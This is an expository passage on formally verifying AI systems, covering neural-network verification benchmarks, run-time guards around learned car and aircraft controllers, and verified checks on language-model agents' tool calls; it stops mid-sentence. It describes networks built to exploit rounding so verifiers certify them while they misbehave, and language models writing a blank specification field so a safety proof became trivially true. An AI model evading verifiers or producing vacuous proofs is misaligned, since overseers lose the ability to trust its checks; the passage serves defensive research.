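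Another example is a satellite that must stay on a set path. No one can guarantee that it will, since a broken fuel line might push it off. The model checker can confirm that once the satellite detects the deviation, it will form the intention to return. Failed attempts to verify such properties also exposed bugs, including one that made the satellite try to move to two places at once.

Fisher and colleagues defend the approach partly by comparing programs with human pilots. We consider a pilot to have acted safely if they used the available information competently, even if it was wrong. Aircraft certification generally assumes that pilots have good intentions, whereas an inspector can check a program's choices exhaustively. The approach also distinguishes a robot that knowingly causes danger from one that does so by mistake, which matters for repairs as well as blame.

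An optimality proof guarantees that a planner makes the best choice given its world model. By this standard, the decision maker who chose Low because the model omitted the risk did nothing wrong.

An agent can meet the standard of never knowingly choosing an unsafe action through ignorance. A robot that never believes anything is unsafe meets it automatically, so removing the robot's pedestrian detector would make the property easier to prove. The proof may also cover only what the agent believes about its own actions. For example, one rule for unmanned aircraft requires a turn to the right when another aircraft approaches head-on, but the verified property is that if the agent believes an object is approaching, it believes its own direction is to the right.

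The comparison with an honest mistake is also weaker for an optimiser. A pilot's errors have many causes, but a planner that maximises predicted value tends to choose actions whose value its model overestimates. Its errors may therefore follow a pattern even if each one is an honest mistake.

Fisher and colleagues recognise that someone must also analyse how accurate the agent's beliefs are, but they leave this to other methods. They also had not yet dealt in detail with probability, learning or planning. In Muehlhauser's interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher explains that the verified part should stay as small as possible because the analysis scales poorly. Planners sit in separate modules below it, and the agent chooses among the plans they offer. After an accident, this verification could help investigators rule out the decision code as the cause, but keeping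 a pedestrian safe also requires the robot's beliefs to be true.

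## What can be proved about the learned component itself

The delivery robot's beliefs about pedestrians come from a trained network that turns camera images into labels. To prove this network correct, an engineer would first need a specification. The specification of "largest element" refers only to a list and a number, which a proof assistant can represent. A specification of "recognises pedestrians" would have to require the network to output "pedestrian" for every image that shows one. But an image is an array of numbers, and whether it shows a pedestrian depends on what was in front of the camera. A person and a life-size photograph of that person can produce the same array, so no definition based on the array alone can be right in both cases.

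Even without such cases, nobody knows how to write the definition, which is why engineers trained a network on examples instead. "Answers helpfully" is even harder to define, because it depends on what the customer wanted and what happens after they read the answer. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020), a report on research needs, accepts that a complete specification of such models is out of reach. It recommends partial specifications, which are conditions that every correct network must meet but that some incorrect ones may meet too.

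### Local robustness

The most studied partial specification is local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x, with radius ε, if it gives the same label to every input that differs from x by at most ε in each coordinate.

A network with two neurons is enough to show how a proof works. Both are ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise:

`h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)`

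`h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)`

`m = h₁ − h₂`

The network answers "pedestrian" if m is positive. For the input (1, 0.5), h₁ is 1.5, h₂ is 0.5 and m is 1.

With ε = 0.2, x₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.7. Adding and subtracting the endpoints gives h₁ between 1.1 and 1.9 and h₂ between 0.1 and 0.9. So m is at least 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2, which proves the label for all of the infinitely many inputs in these intervals using only a few additions and subtractions.

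With ε = 0.3, the same method puts h₁ between 0.9 and 2.1 and h₂ between 0 and 1.1. The lower bound on m is now −0.2, so the proof fails. But this is a false alarm. The bound combines the smallest h₁, which needs a small x₁, with the largest h₂, which needs a large x₁. A verifier can remove the false alarm by splitting on the second neuron:

- If x₁ − x₂ is positive, then m = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.4.
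- Otherwise h₂ is 0, and m = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.9.

The label therefore cannot change at ε = 0.3, or at any ε below 0.5. Interval bounds alone are enough to prove this only for ε below 0.25. Splitting is exact, but n neurons of uncertain sign can require 2ⁿ cases. The best verifiers therefore split sparingly and use bounds that track how each neuron depends on the inputs, so terms like x₁ can cancel.

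A local robustness proof shows that a network gives the same label to every image close to a chosen one, whether or not that label is right. If the network misses a pedestrian in the chosen image, it also misses them in all the neighbouring images. Robustness can't hold around every image, because a long series of tiny changes can turn a picture of a pedestrian into a picture of an empty street, and a network that labels both correctly must change its answer somewhere along the way. Engineers therefore prove robustness around selected test images. A photograph taken a second later will usually lie outside the proved region.

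### Rules for networks with few inputs

When the inputs are physical quantities, a specification can cover a whole region of inputs instead of the surroundings of one example. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and one version uses 45 networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. Each network's five inputs describe the encounter, including the distance to the other aircraft and both speeds. Its five outputs are scores for possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. One rule is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

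In 2017 Katz and colleagues checked such rules with a solver called Reluplex. Once a solver fixes which neurons are active, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can check the rule. There are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons, so Reluplex treated a neuron's two states as separate cases only when it could not make progress otherwise. Some checks took days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools in an annual contest for verifiers each settled all 186 questions about these networks, in less than two minutes per question (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The rule held in 139 cases, and the tools found a counterexample in the other 47.

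### Contracts for perception

The robot's guard relied on a contract about its distance sensor. If a network estimates the distance from a camera image, the contract might be that the estimate is within one metre of the true distance. This is precise enough to serve as an assumption in a proof about the guard or a whole vehicle. But the true distance is not part of the image, so no proof about the network alone can establish the contract.

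One way around this is to include a model of the camera. In a benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, a generator network produces a picture from five numbers, one for the distance to the vehicle ahead and four for the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. When the two are joined into a single network, a verifier can check whether the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. The best tools proved 8 of 21 such properties and refuted 12. A proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, and only tests can show whether those pictures resemble real streets.

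*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes using a separately trained network as part of the specification. An engineer could then require the steering network to slow the car whenever this reference network detects a pedestrian. Regulators might publish such reference networks. The proof would expose disagreements between the two networks, but it would not catch a pedestrian that both miss.

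Engineers can also test the distance estimates on images with known distances. This gives an upper bound, like MLCert's, on how often the contract fails on similar images, but the proof about the guard assumes that the contract never fails.

### How far verifiers have come

The 2025 competition had eight teams (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). In 2026 there were 13 tools and 3,373 questions in the main track, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94 percent of the questions. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks.

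| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu rules | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Filter for sentences | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Distance in generated pictures | 500,000 to 68 million | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

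The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool proved all 18 properties for VGG16, which cover changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image, but left more than a third of the properties for the tiny transformers unresolved.

Training a network to be easy to verify helps, but can make it less accurate. One of the competition's image classifiers trained this way labels 83.5 percent of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66 percent of the labels are both correct and robust to changes of 2/255 per colour value. A classifier of the same design, trained to withstand changes of 8/255, labels only 57.2 percent correctly, with proofs for 35.5 percent.

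### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind language models, are hard to verify because of attention. An attention head computes a "query" for one token (a word or part of a word) and multiplies it by the "keys" of other tokens to decide how much to take from each. If the tokens can vary, both factors vary, and their product is harder to bound than a sum with fixed weights. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that finding the exact worst case for a single head is NP-hard, even with two tokens, if the query can vary too. This means no efficient general method exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

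Approximate bounds are still possible. Ataei computed them for every attention head of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and they were typically four to twenty times tighter than a standard method's. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies properties of attention in the first two layers of the same model. Liu, Zhang and Zhao tested a verifier for complete networks on ten small transformers that classify text as positive or negative (*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, 2026). They describe the field as at a very early stage.

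Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, bounded the differences between components of language models and the simpler networks that researchers use to interpret them. They say verifiers don't yet scale to a full language model, so they propose verifying one block at a time. Every output of a block must then lie in the region of inputs for which the next block has a proof. So far those regions are too small, by a factor of about five in one layer of GPT-2.

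A stronger verifier would not always help, because the property may be false. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym changed the model's predicted next token in 21 percent of cases. This may not be a fault, since a different word can be a good reason to continue a sentence differently.

A proof about all possible texts looks even further away. GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every string, unless a compact rule describes the inputs of interest. Verifiers that use the model's weights can in principle avoid this limit, but they currently handle only components and small models.

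### Checking the verifiers

Network verifiers are large programs and have bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave a wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once. The winner had one such failure. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers had an AI system write it over two months.

Some benchmarks cannot reveal wrong answers. A tool called ACT reported that the property held in all 200 questions about vision transformers. The benchmark's designers had removed images for which they could find a counterexample, so a program that always output "holds" would have received the same score.

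Certificates address this problem. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. To make the claim that none exists checkable too, *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) extends the verifier Marabou to output a proof tree with a leaf for each case. In the two-neuron example with ε = 0.3, one leaf covers the case where x₁ − x₂ is positive. A counterexample there would need 2x₂ ≤ 0, but x₂ is at least 0.2. Doubling the second inequality and combining it with the first gives 0.4 ≤ 0, which is impossible. The leaf needs to store only the weights 1 and 2, which play the same role as SoPlex's dual solution. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such weights exist whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution.

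In experiments, the checker rejected 77 leaves, probably because of rounding in Marabou. The checker was an unverified C++ program. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) moves it to Imandra, a programming language with a built-in proof assistant, and uses exact arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) proves the core of the checker correct, including its use of Farkas' lemma. Marabou still simplifies each question before it starts recording a proof, and the certificate doesn't cover that step. The competition's organisers want to require proofs from all tools eventually.

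### From the network to the program around it

A theorem about a network is stated in the network's raw numbers, while the rest of the robot's software works in metres. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call this mismatch the embedding gap. They divide the proof into three steps. The first is to prove that the network has a property stated in its own units. The second is to use that result to prove that the network and its surrounding conversion code together have the intended property. The third is to use the second result to prove that the larger program meets its specification.

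Suppose the network's output of 0 to 1 represents 0 to 50 metres. The contract "within one metre" then becomes "within 0.02". If an engineer later changes the range to 100 metres but leaves 0.02 in the verifier's input file, the verifier will prove only that the output is accurate to within two metres, while the guard's proof still assumes one metre.

*Vehicle* (Daggitt and Kokke, 2024) presents a language designed to prevent such errors. The engineer writes the property once, in meaningful units, together with the conversions. Vehicle's compiler translates it for the tools that train the network, the automated verifier and a proof assistant such as Agda. In the proof assistant, a proof about the whole program can then use the network's property as a fact.

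The network that the verifier analyses may also differ from the one that runs, because engineers usually convert it to another file format first. If the converted version handles image borders differently, a robustness proof about it does not cover the network that runs. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by defining networks in Lean, so that execution, training and verification all use the same definition. Lean also checks certificates from outside verifiers against that definition. Array dimensions are part of the types, like the list lengths in Idris. But fast execution still relies on graphics-card code outside the proof, as George and colleagues state explicitly.

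### Rounding as a way in

Most network verifiers model a network's arithmetic as exact real-number arithmetic, but deployed networks round after each operation. In common 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting before adding 1 gives 1. A network's output can therefore depend on the order in which a processor adds the numbers.

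In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard used rounding errors to find images that violated a verifier's robustness guarantees. Their attacks started from synthetic images. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports violations within the certified radius of unaltered test images.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) went further and designed networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Such a network could use a sum like the one above as its switch, behaving well when the result is 1 and badly when it is 0.

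A safety margin around the proved bounds may be enough for a team that verifies its own network, since accidental rounding errors are usually small. It won't protect a buyer who receives a network and a certificate from an untrusted supplier, because the supplier can build the network to magnify the error. A sound proof would have to cover every order of operations and every precision that the deployed hardware might use, which Szász and colleagues argue is much harder to compute. Jia and Rinard suggest quantized networks, which avoid floating-point arithmetic.

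### What partial specifications are worth

*Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) surveys the properties of neural networks that can be stated formally. Besides robustness, these include monotonicity (a larger input never gives a smaller output), fairness, and requirements on the whole system that contains the network. A system-level requirement such as "the robot never hits anyone" can be stated in terms of positions, without defining a pedestrian in pixels, but proving it still requires assumptions about perception.

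Some of these properties are already useful to industry. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that predict how long an aircraft component will last, along with questions about their robustness, monotonicity and expected ranges. Seven tools in the 2026 competition settled all 62 questions, showing that the property failed in 17 of them. Each failure gives engineers a concrete fault to investigate, even though nobody has a complete specification of a good prediction.

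A sceptic can reply that such a list leaves out everything that matters for general language models. Whether an answer is honest and helpful depends on its meaning and on facts about the world, so a model could meet every formal condition and still give dangerous advice. The competition's sentence filter shows how hard it is even to approximate meaning in a formal condition. The filter has to recognise, for example, questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. Its designers generated paraphrases of each question, converted each paraphrase into a list of 30 numbers, and drew a box around the resulting points. The verifier checks whether the filter gives every point in the box the right label. But the proof does not cover the conversion, some paraphrases fall outside the box, and some points in the box correspond to no sentence. Even with these limits, 662 of the 1,080 properties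 were false.

Researchers can prove some properties of generated text, even for large models. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes a defence against an attacker who tampers with training documents. The defence divides the documents among many models, which vote on each token. Suppose the winning token gets 60 votes and a harmful one gets 2. If each tampered document can affect only one model, 28 of them can switch at most 28 votes from the winner to the harmful token, and the winner still leads 32 to 30. This proof doesn't depend on the models' size or internal workings. It limits what the attacker can change, but the original answer may already have been bad.

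Some properties that matter are easy to formalise, though helpfulness is not. For example, it matters to a shop that its refund agent never pays out more than 100 euros without approval, and this rule concerns only a number in a tool call. Proving that the language model always follows the rule would mean covering every conversation a customer could have with it. It is far easier to check the number after the model has written it.

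## Guards that hold whatever the learned controller proposes

Engineers can check the actions that a learned controller in a car or aircraft proposes, just as they can check the refund agent's tool calls. A small, formally verified program either allows each proposed action or replaces it with a safe one. The proof doesn't depend on the controller's weights, so it holds even if the network is badly trained.

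### A proposal and a fallback

In the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, an advanced controller that nobody has to certify runs the machine most of the time. A decision module switches to a simple baseline controller before the machine leaves the safe region. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) notes that this design matters more as advanced controllers come to use machine learning. Engineers have applied Simplex to remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics, according to *S3A* (2012). *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that in Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, the fallback is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

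The switch has to come before failure is unavoidable. Suppose a car approaches a cliff on a road divided into cells. In each step it can change its speed by at most one, and it then moves as many cells as its new speed. At speed 3 with two cells left, the car is still on the road but can no longer avoid going over. It can slow to 2, which takes it to the edge, and then only to 1, which takes it over.

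Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, find such doomed states by treating control as a game against the environment. The computation starts with all states in which nothing bad has happened. It removes every state that has no action certain to lead to a remaining state, and repeats this until nothing more drops out. In the example, speed 2 at the edge goes in the first round. Speed 3 with two cells left goes in the second, because its best action leads to the state just removed. (Viability in Botta and colleagues' planner follows the same pattern for a fixed number of steps.)

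The resulting shield permits only actions that lead to the remaining states. It can give the learner a list of permitted actions in advance or correct the learner's choice afterwards. Either way, it interferes as little as its model of the environment allows. That model can be coarse, but it must include everything the real environment might do. Since the shield does not depend on how the controller works internally, engineers can retrain the controller for a new reward without recomputing the shield. *Follow the STARs* (2025) contrasts this approach with methods that build the safety requirement into the controller.

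### How much room a car needs

Real speeds and distances vary continuously, so no program can list all the states. Differential dynamic logic describes them with formulas. Programs in this logic can combine differential equations with ordinary commands, and the proof assistant KeYmaera X checks proofs about them. Platzer (2019) reports in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* that the critical core of KeYmaera X is under 2,000 lines, although the tool passes questions about real arithmetic to Mathematica or the solver Z3.

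A typical safety theorem has the form

`Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe`

Ctrl is the controller's choice, Plant is the physical motion until the next choice, and the star means any number of rounds. The square brackets mean "after every possible run". The theorem therefore means that if Init holds at the start, Safe holds however long the system runs and whichever permitted actions the controller chooses.

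Take a car at distance d from a stationary obstacle, with speed v. It can brake at B or accelerate at A, and its controller runs at least once every e seconds. Let G(v) be the distance beyond which acceleration is safe. Then:

- Ctrl: brake, or, if d > G(v), accelerate.
- Plant: d′ = −v and v′ = a for at most e seconds, while v ≥ 0. Here a is −B or A.
- Safe: d > 0.

Braking is always permitted. A learned controller can choose any action, but the guard replaces "accelerate" with "brake" whenever d is too small.

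To find G, assume the worst. The car accelerates for a full cycle before it can react again, which takes it e·v + A·e²/2 metres and raises its speed to v + A·e. It must then still have room to stop:

`G(v) = e·v + A·e²/2 + (v + A·e)²/(2B)`

Expanding the square and collecting terms gives

`G(v) = v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)·(A·e²/2 + e·v)`

For v = 20 m/s, B = 5 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and e = 0.1 s, the braking distance from the current speed is 40 metres. The other part is 1.4 × 2.01, or about 2.8 metres, so the car may accelerate only if the obstacle is more than about 42.8 metres away.

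The proof needs an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and still holds after every round. Here it is d > v²/(2B), meaning the car can still stop in time. While the car brakes, d and the braking distance v²/(2B) both shrink at rate v, since the derivative of v²/(2B) is v·v′/B = −v. The margin between them stays constant. If the car accelerates, the required room grows throughout the cycle, so the worst moment is the end of the cycle, which the guard already accounts for. The invariant implies d > 0 because a braking distance is never negative. Because the invariant holds after every round, the theorem covers a trip of any length.

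*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) uses KeYmaera X's predecessor to prove this guard for robots that drive along curves. It also proves a version for controllers that can choose any acceleration between −B and A. That version replaces A with the chosen acceleration, so a car holding its speed needs 42.0 metres instead of 42.8.

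This substitution can underestimate the stopping distance. If a car at 2 m/s brakes gently at 4 m/s² and its cycle lasts one second, it stops after 0.5 metres. The formula gives only 0.4 because it applies the braking for the whole cycle, as if the car rolled backwards after stopping. Mitsch and colleagues therefore use a separate formula when the car would stop within the cycle.

### Errors in sensors and brakes

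If the real brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the car needs about 53 metres. A car that accelerates at the 42.8-metre limit and then brakes will hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s (33 km/h). The theorem does not cover this car, just as it does not cover the delivery robot on wet leaves.

Engineers can account for such errors in the guard if they know how large the errors can be. Mitsch and colleagues proved a separate theorem for each kind of error below and for moving obstacles. Each distance is for the same car at 20 m/s with only one of these changes applied.

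| What may go wrong | Change to the guard | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 42.8 m |
| The measured position is off by up to 1 m | Add 1 m | 43.8 m |
| The measured speed is off by up to 0.5 m/s | Use the measured speed plus 0.5 | 44.9 m |
| The obstacle approaches at up to 1.5 m/s | Add 1.5 m for each second until the car stops | 49.0 m |
| The brakes deliver at least 80 percent of B | Replace B by 0.8·B | 53.0 m |

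Combining all four allowances gives about 64.5 metres, half as much again as the original guard.

The proof accounts for a perception network through its position error. Under the one-metre contract from the previous section, the guard adds a margin of one metre. The theorem applies only if the contract holds in every cycle, but at ten images per second, a network that meets it for 99.9 percent of images breaks it about once every 100 seconds. Most of these errors would do no harm because no obstacle is near the limit, but a guarantee that allowed for them would have to be probabilistic.

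An obstacle that the sensors can't detect at all needs a different rule. Mitsch and colleagues verified one that requires the robot to always be able to stop within the area its sensors covered when it chose its path. Obstacles outside that area are responsible for staying out of the way.

### Checking the model while the car drives

Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex method derives run-time checks from a proved model and produces a proof that the checks are correct. One check, the controller monitor, tests whether the model permits the proposed action, as the guard above does. Another, the model monitor, compares the observed motion with the predicted motion.

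Platzer illustrates the model monitor with a bouncing ball. To keep the formulas simple, the model assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces. The proof is valid, but every real ball fails the monitor's check, which shows that the assumption is unrealistic. Similarly, a tenth of a second of braking should reduce the car's speed from 20 to 19.5 m/s. If a precise sensor reads 19.6, the brakes are weaker than the model assumes.

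The monitor may detect weak brakes too late to help. If it detects them when the car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 40 metres from an obstacle, the car still needs 50 metres to stop. The monitor helps most if the car has already braked somewhere safe, for instance at the start of a trip.

The checks are also formulas about exact real numbers, which processors only approximate. VeriPhy, published in 2018, uses a chain of theorem provers to extend the proof to machine code. It generates a program containing the monitors and the fallback, proves that the program's machine arithmetic is sound, and compiles it with the verified compiler CakeML. The learned controller stays outside this program and is not verified. The proof therefore accounts for rounding errors and rules out compiler bugs, but it still depends on the sensors and the physical assumptions.

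A fixed guard must assume the weakest brakes the car might have, which can make it very cautious. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proves a guard safe with unknown quantities left as parameters, and lets the system tighten the bounds on them as it collects measurements. If all we know about our car's brakes is that they deliver at least 3 m/s², the car needs 70.0 metres, but this falls to 47.3 metres once measurements raise the bound to 4.5 m/s².

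The proof requires that tighter bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. Because measurements are noisy, the guarantee is probabilistic. Feng and colleagues' simplest example is a train whose unknown quantities are also assumed to stay constant. A car that learned its braking power on dry asphalt and made the same assumption would overestimate that power on wet leaves. Another version lets the track's unknown slope vary, up to a known rate, and loosens the bound on the slope as the train moves away from where the slope was measured.

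### Learning behind a guard

In 2018 Fulton and Platzer used ModelPlex monitors to make reinforcement learning safe. It is easiest to add the guard after training, but the guard then changes some of the agent's actions, so the agent faces a different environment from the one it trained in and may perform poorly. If the guard is active during training, the agent learns immediately that an action is dangerous, instead of having to trace a later crash back to it. Platzer reports that this feedback sped up learning significantly in experiments. However, the agent may come to rely on the guard's corrections.

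Fulton and Platzer also studied agents in situations that the model describes badly, and found in experiments that rewarding an agent for moving back towards the conditions that the proof assumes let it recover safely. In 2019 they added a method for agents with several candidate models. The agent takes only actions that are safe under all the remaining models and discards each model whose predictions prove wrong. With candidate braking powers of 3, 4 and 5, the car would start with the 70-metre guard and relax it after ruling out 3. The safety proof assumes that at least one candidate is right.

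*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) tested guards on a simulated motorway. A neural network controlled a car behind another, choosing whether to brake, hold its speed or accelerate. It had trained in a simulator where the car in front rarely braked hard. When that car made an emergency stop, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs without a guard. Adding a guard prevented all crashes and raised the average reward from 5.4 to 16.5.

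The researchers compared two kinds of guard and found that they achieved the same reward. One replaced every unsafe choice with braking. The other, Fulton and Platzer's Justified Speculative Control, took the network's most likely choice among the permitted ones, so it could hold the car's speed where the first guard would have braked.

All the runs started in states where the car could still avoid a crash, and the guard was a Python program without VeriPhy's compilation proof. The simulator also didn't match the written specification, because in its default configuration the "brake" action lowered a target speed by 5 m/s. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would get a new target of 15 m/s and speed up. Prebet and colleagues switched to another configuration and retrained the network. They also had to relax the model monitor, which would otherwise have disabled Justified Speculative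 Control in most states.

### Aircraft, and networks that need no guard

ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed, advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. According to Platzer, writing its optimised policy into a KeYmaera X model would have taken about half a trillion cases. Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved for which positions and speeds each advisory is safe, and separately compared the system's actual advice with these results.

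In outline, the theorem is that the aircraft never collide if every new advisory lies in its safe region. It relies on assumptions such as a limit on the pilot's reaction time. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses this case to show how engineers can replace the definition of the safe region and easily carry over the safety proof.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) report in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that Jeannin and colleagues' analysis showed the original ACAS X proposal was unsafe. Teuber and colleagues then examined neural networks that encode this kind of collision-avoidance advice. The rules for the ACAS Xu networks in the previous section concern single answers, whereas Teuber and colleagues wanted to prove that two aircraft stay apart for as long as the pilot follows the network.

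Their method asks whether the network would ever need a guard:

`if the invariant holds, the network's action passes the guard`

For the car, this means that d > G(v) must hold whenever d > v²/(2B) and the network chooses to accelerate. This condition involves only the network's inputs and outputs, so a network verifier can check it without simulating any motion. If it holds, the theorem about the car applies to the network for trips of any length, and the car can run without the guard.

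Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, but braking distance depends on the square of speed. Teuber and colleagues' tool approximates such curves with linear pieces, then checks each apparent counterexample against the exact formula. For the aircraft networks, it split the question into 19,000 separate queries, while a naive method might have produced 39 trillion.

The networks had 270 neurons. Teuber and colleagues studied eight cases, one for each previous advisory, with the other aircraft in level flight. Only the two cases in which the pilot had previously been told not to climb or not to descend were safe. In each of the other six, the tool found thousands of regions with counterexamples. In one example, the network issues an advisory to descend after an earlier one to climb, which leads to a near mid-air collision six seconds later. When the other aircraft could climb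 or descend, there were counterexamples even in the two cases that had been safe. The analysis left out the advisory "clear of conflict".

Prebet and colleagues applied the same method to cars and showed that a network can pass many tests and still make unsafe choices. They retrained their network with many more emergency stops, and it then completed 1,000 test runs behind a hard-braking car without a crash. The verifier still found 11,059 regions with unsafe choices, and simulations started from those regions produced 8,713 crashes behind a hard-braking car. In 40 of these, the simulated car would have crashed even with emergency braking, which the theorem rules out. The simulator's coarse time steps caused this discrepancy. With finer steps, emergency braking prevented a crash in all 40 cases, but the network still crashed in almost all of them.

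A guard is therefore more practical for most current networks, because it makes even a network that fails verification safe to run, as long as the model's assumptions hold. Verification is more useful where no good fallback exists.

### What a guard leaves open

A controller that never moves satisfies the braking theorem, so Mitsch and colleagues also proved that their robots can reach a goal and pass an intersection under certain conditions. No such theorem follows for a learned controller behind the guard. It might keep proposing unsafe actions, which the guard would reject, leaving the car stopped.

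A guard's usefulness also depends on how detailed its model is. A guard that treats the car ahead as a stationary obstacle requires a gap of 42.8 metres at 72 km/h (20 m/s), and other drivers will keep moving into it. Prebet and colleagues' guard accounts for the distance the car ahead needs to stop. If that car is travelling at the same speed and can brake at no more than 8 m/s², it needs at least 25 metres, so a gap of 17.8 metres is enough. This adds the assumption that the car ahead never slows faster than its brakes allow. If it runs into a lorry, it will, and the theorem doesn't cover the car behind.

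A safe fallback may not exist either. The theorems exclude starting states in which a crash is unavoidable, but a child who steps out from behind a parked van 15 metres ahead puts the car in such a state. Braking is still the best response, but it isn't guaranteed to prevent a crash. An aircraft can't stop, and a robot that can may stop in the path of a vehicle that has no time to react. The basic theorem for moving obstacles doesn't rule this out, because it covers only collisions that happen while the robot is moving. Mitsch and colleagues proved a stricter rule that leaves others room to brake if they react within a known time.

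Fallbacks can also conflict. Prebet and colleagues' theorem covers only one other car, and the fallback is to brake if that car is ahead and accelerate if it is behind. A driver with one car close ahead and another close behind would need to do both at once.

The fallback must also run on time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the Simplex guarantee requires the safety controller and the decision module to execute in every control cycle, so an operating system crash can end the guarantee. One remedy, used in a design that *S3A* describes, is to run both on separate hardware. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace the advance proof of the fallback controller with run-time checks, so even a neural network can serve as the fallback. In their case study, neural networks kept groups of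 F-16 aircraft from colliding despite occasional unsafe commands.

Finally, a guard protects only what its variables describe. The braking theorem has variables for distance, speed and acceleration, but none for a standing bus passenger, so it permits an emergency stop that throws the passenger to the floor. An engineer can limit braking by choosing a smaller B, but this lengthens every stopping distance and doesn't address other harms missing from the model.

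## Proofs about the tool calls of language-model agents

A language model only produces text, so the refund agent's tool call doesn't affect the shop's money until an ordinary program executes it. That program can check the call first, as a car's guard checks a proposed acceleration. The check requires information about whose order it is, what it cost and what has already happened in the conversation, but no model of brakes or motion. The fallback is also easier than in a car, because blocking a call usually leaves the order database unchanged.

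### A model that may output anything

A proof about the program surrounding a language model can leave the model itself unspecified. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) does this in Dafny by declaring the model as a method without a body. The declaration gives Dafny only the type of the method's result, so Dafny has to prove the surrounding program safe for every action of that type. Replacing the model with a more capable or a malicious one doesn't affect the proof.

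The central loop of PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, has been verified. The proof shows that, whatever sequence of actions the model chooses, the loop reads only files inside a permitted folder, calls only tools on an approved list and stops after a set number of steps.

The guarantee covers only conditions on actions, their arguments and the system's state, so it can't ensure that an answer is true. It can also be empty, as happened in some runs when Moon and Varshney had language models write the specification and the proof. In those runs, the model could see the program's code and identified that the template for the safety property didn't fit the agent. It left the unsuitable field blank, which made the condition on that field trivially true, just as every file in an empty log lies inside the permitted folder. Dafny accepted the proof, and three extra checks for weak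 specifications didn't detect the problem.

### LeanGuard's policies

Many of a shop's rules depend on earlier events, such as whether the customer has confirmed a refund. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, present a guard for rules of this kind. The agent writes ordinary tool calls, and the guard checks each one against a policy written in Lean:

1. The program that hosts the agent intercepts the call before it reaches the tool.
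2. An adapter takes a snapshot of the real database and derives the facts that the policy needs, such as who owns the order.
3. LeanGuard evaluates the policy on the call, these facts and the history of earlier events.
4. If the policy allows the call, LeanGuard records that the call is under way, lets it run and then records the outcome.

LeanGuard records each call before running it because an agent may request the same refund again while the payment system is slow to answer. If LeanGuard recorded only completed refunds, it would allow the second request too.

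A policy consists of permits, requirements and forbids. LeanGuard allows a call under this condition:

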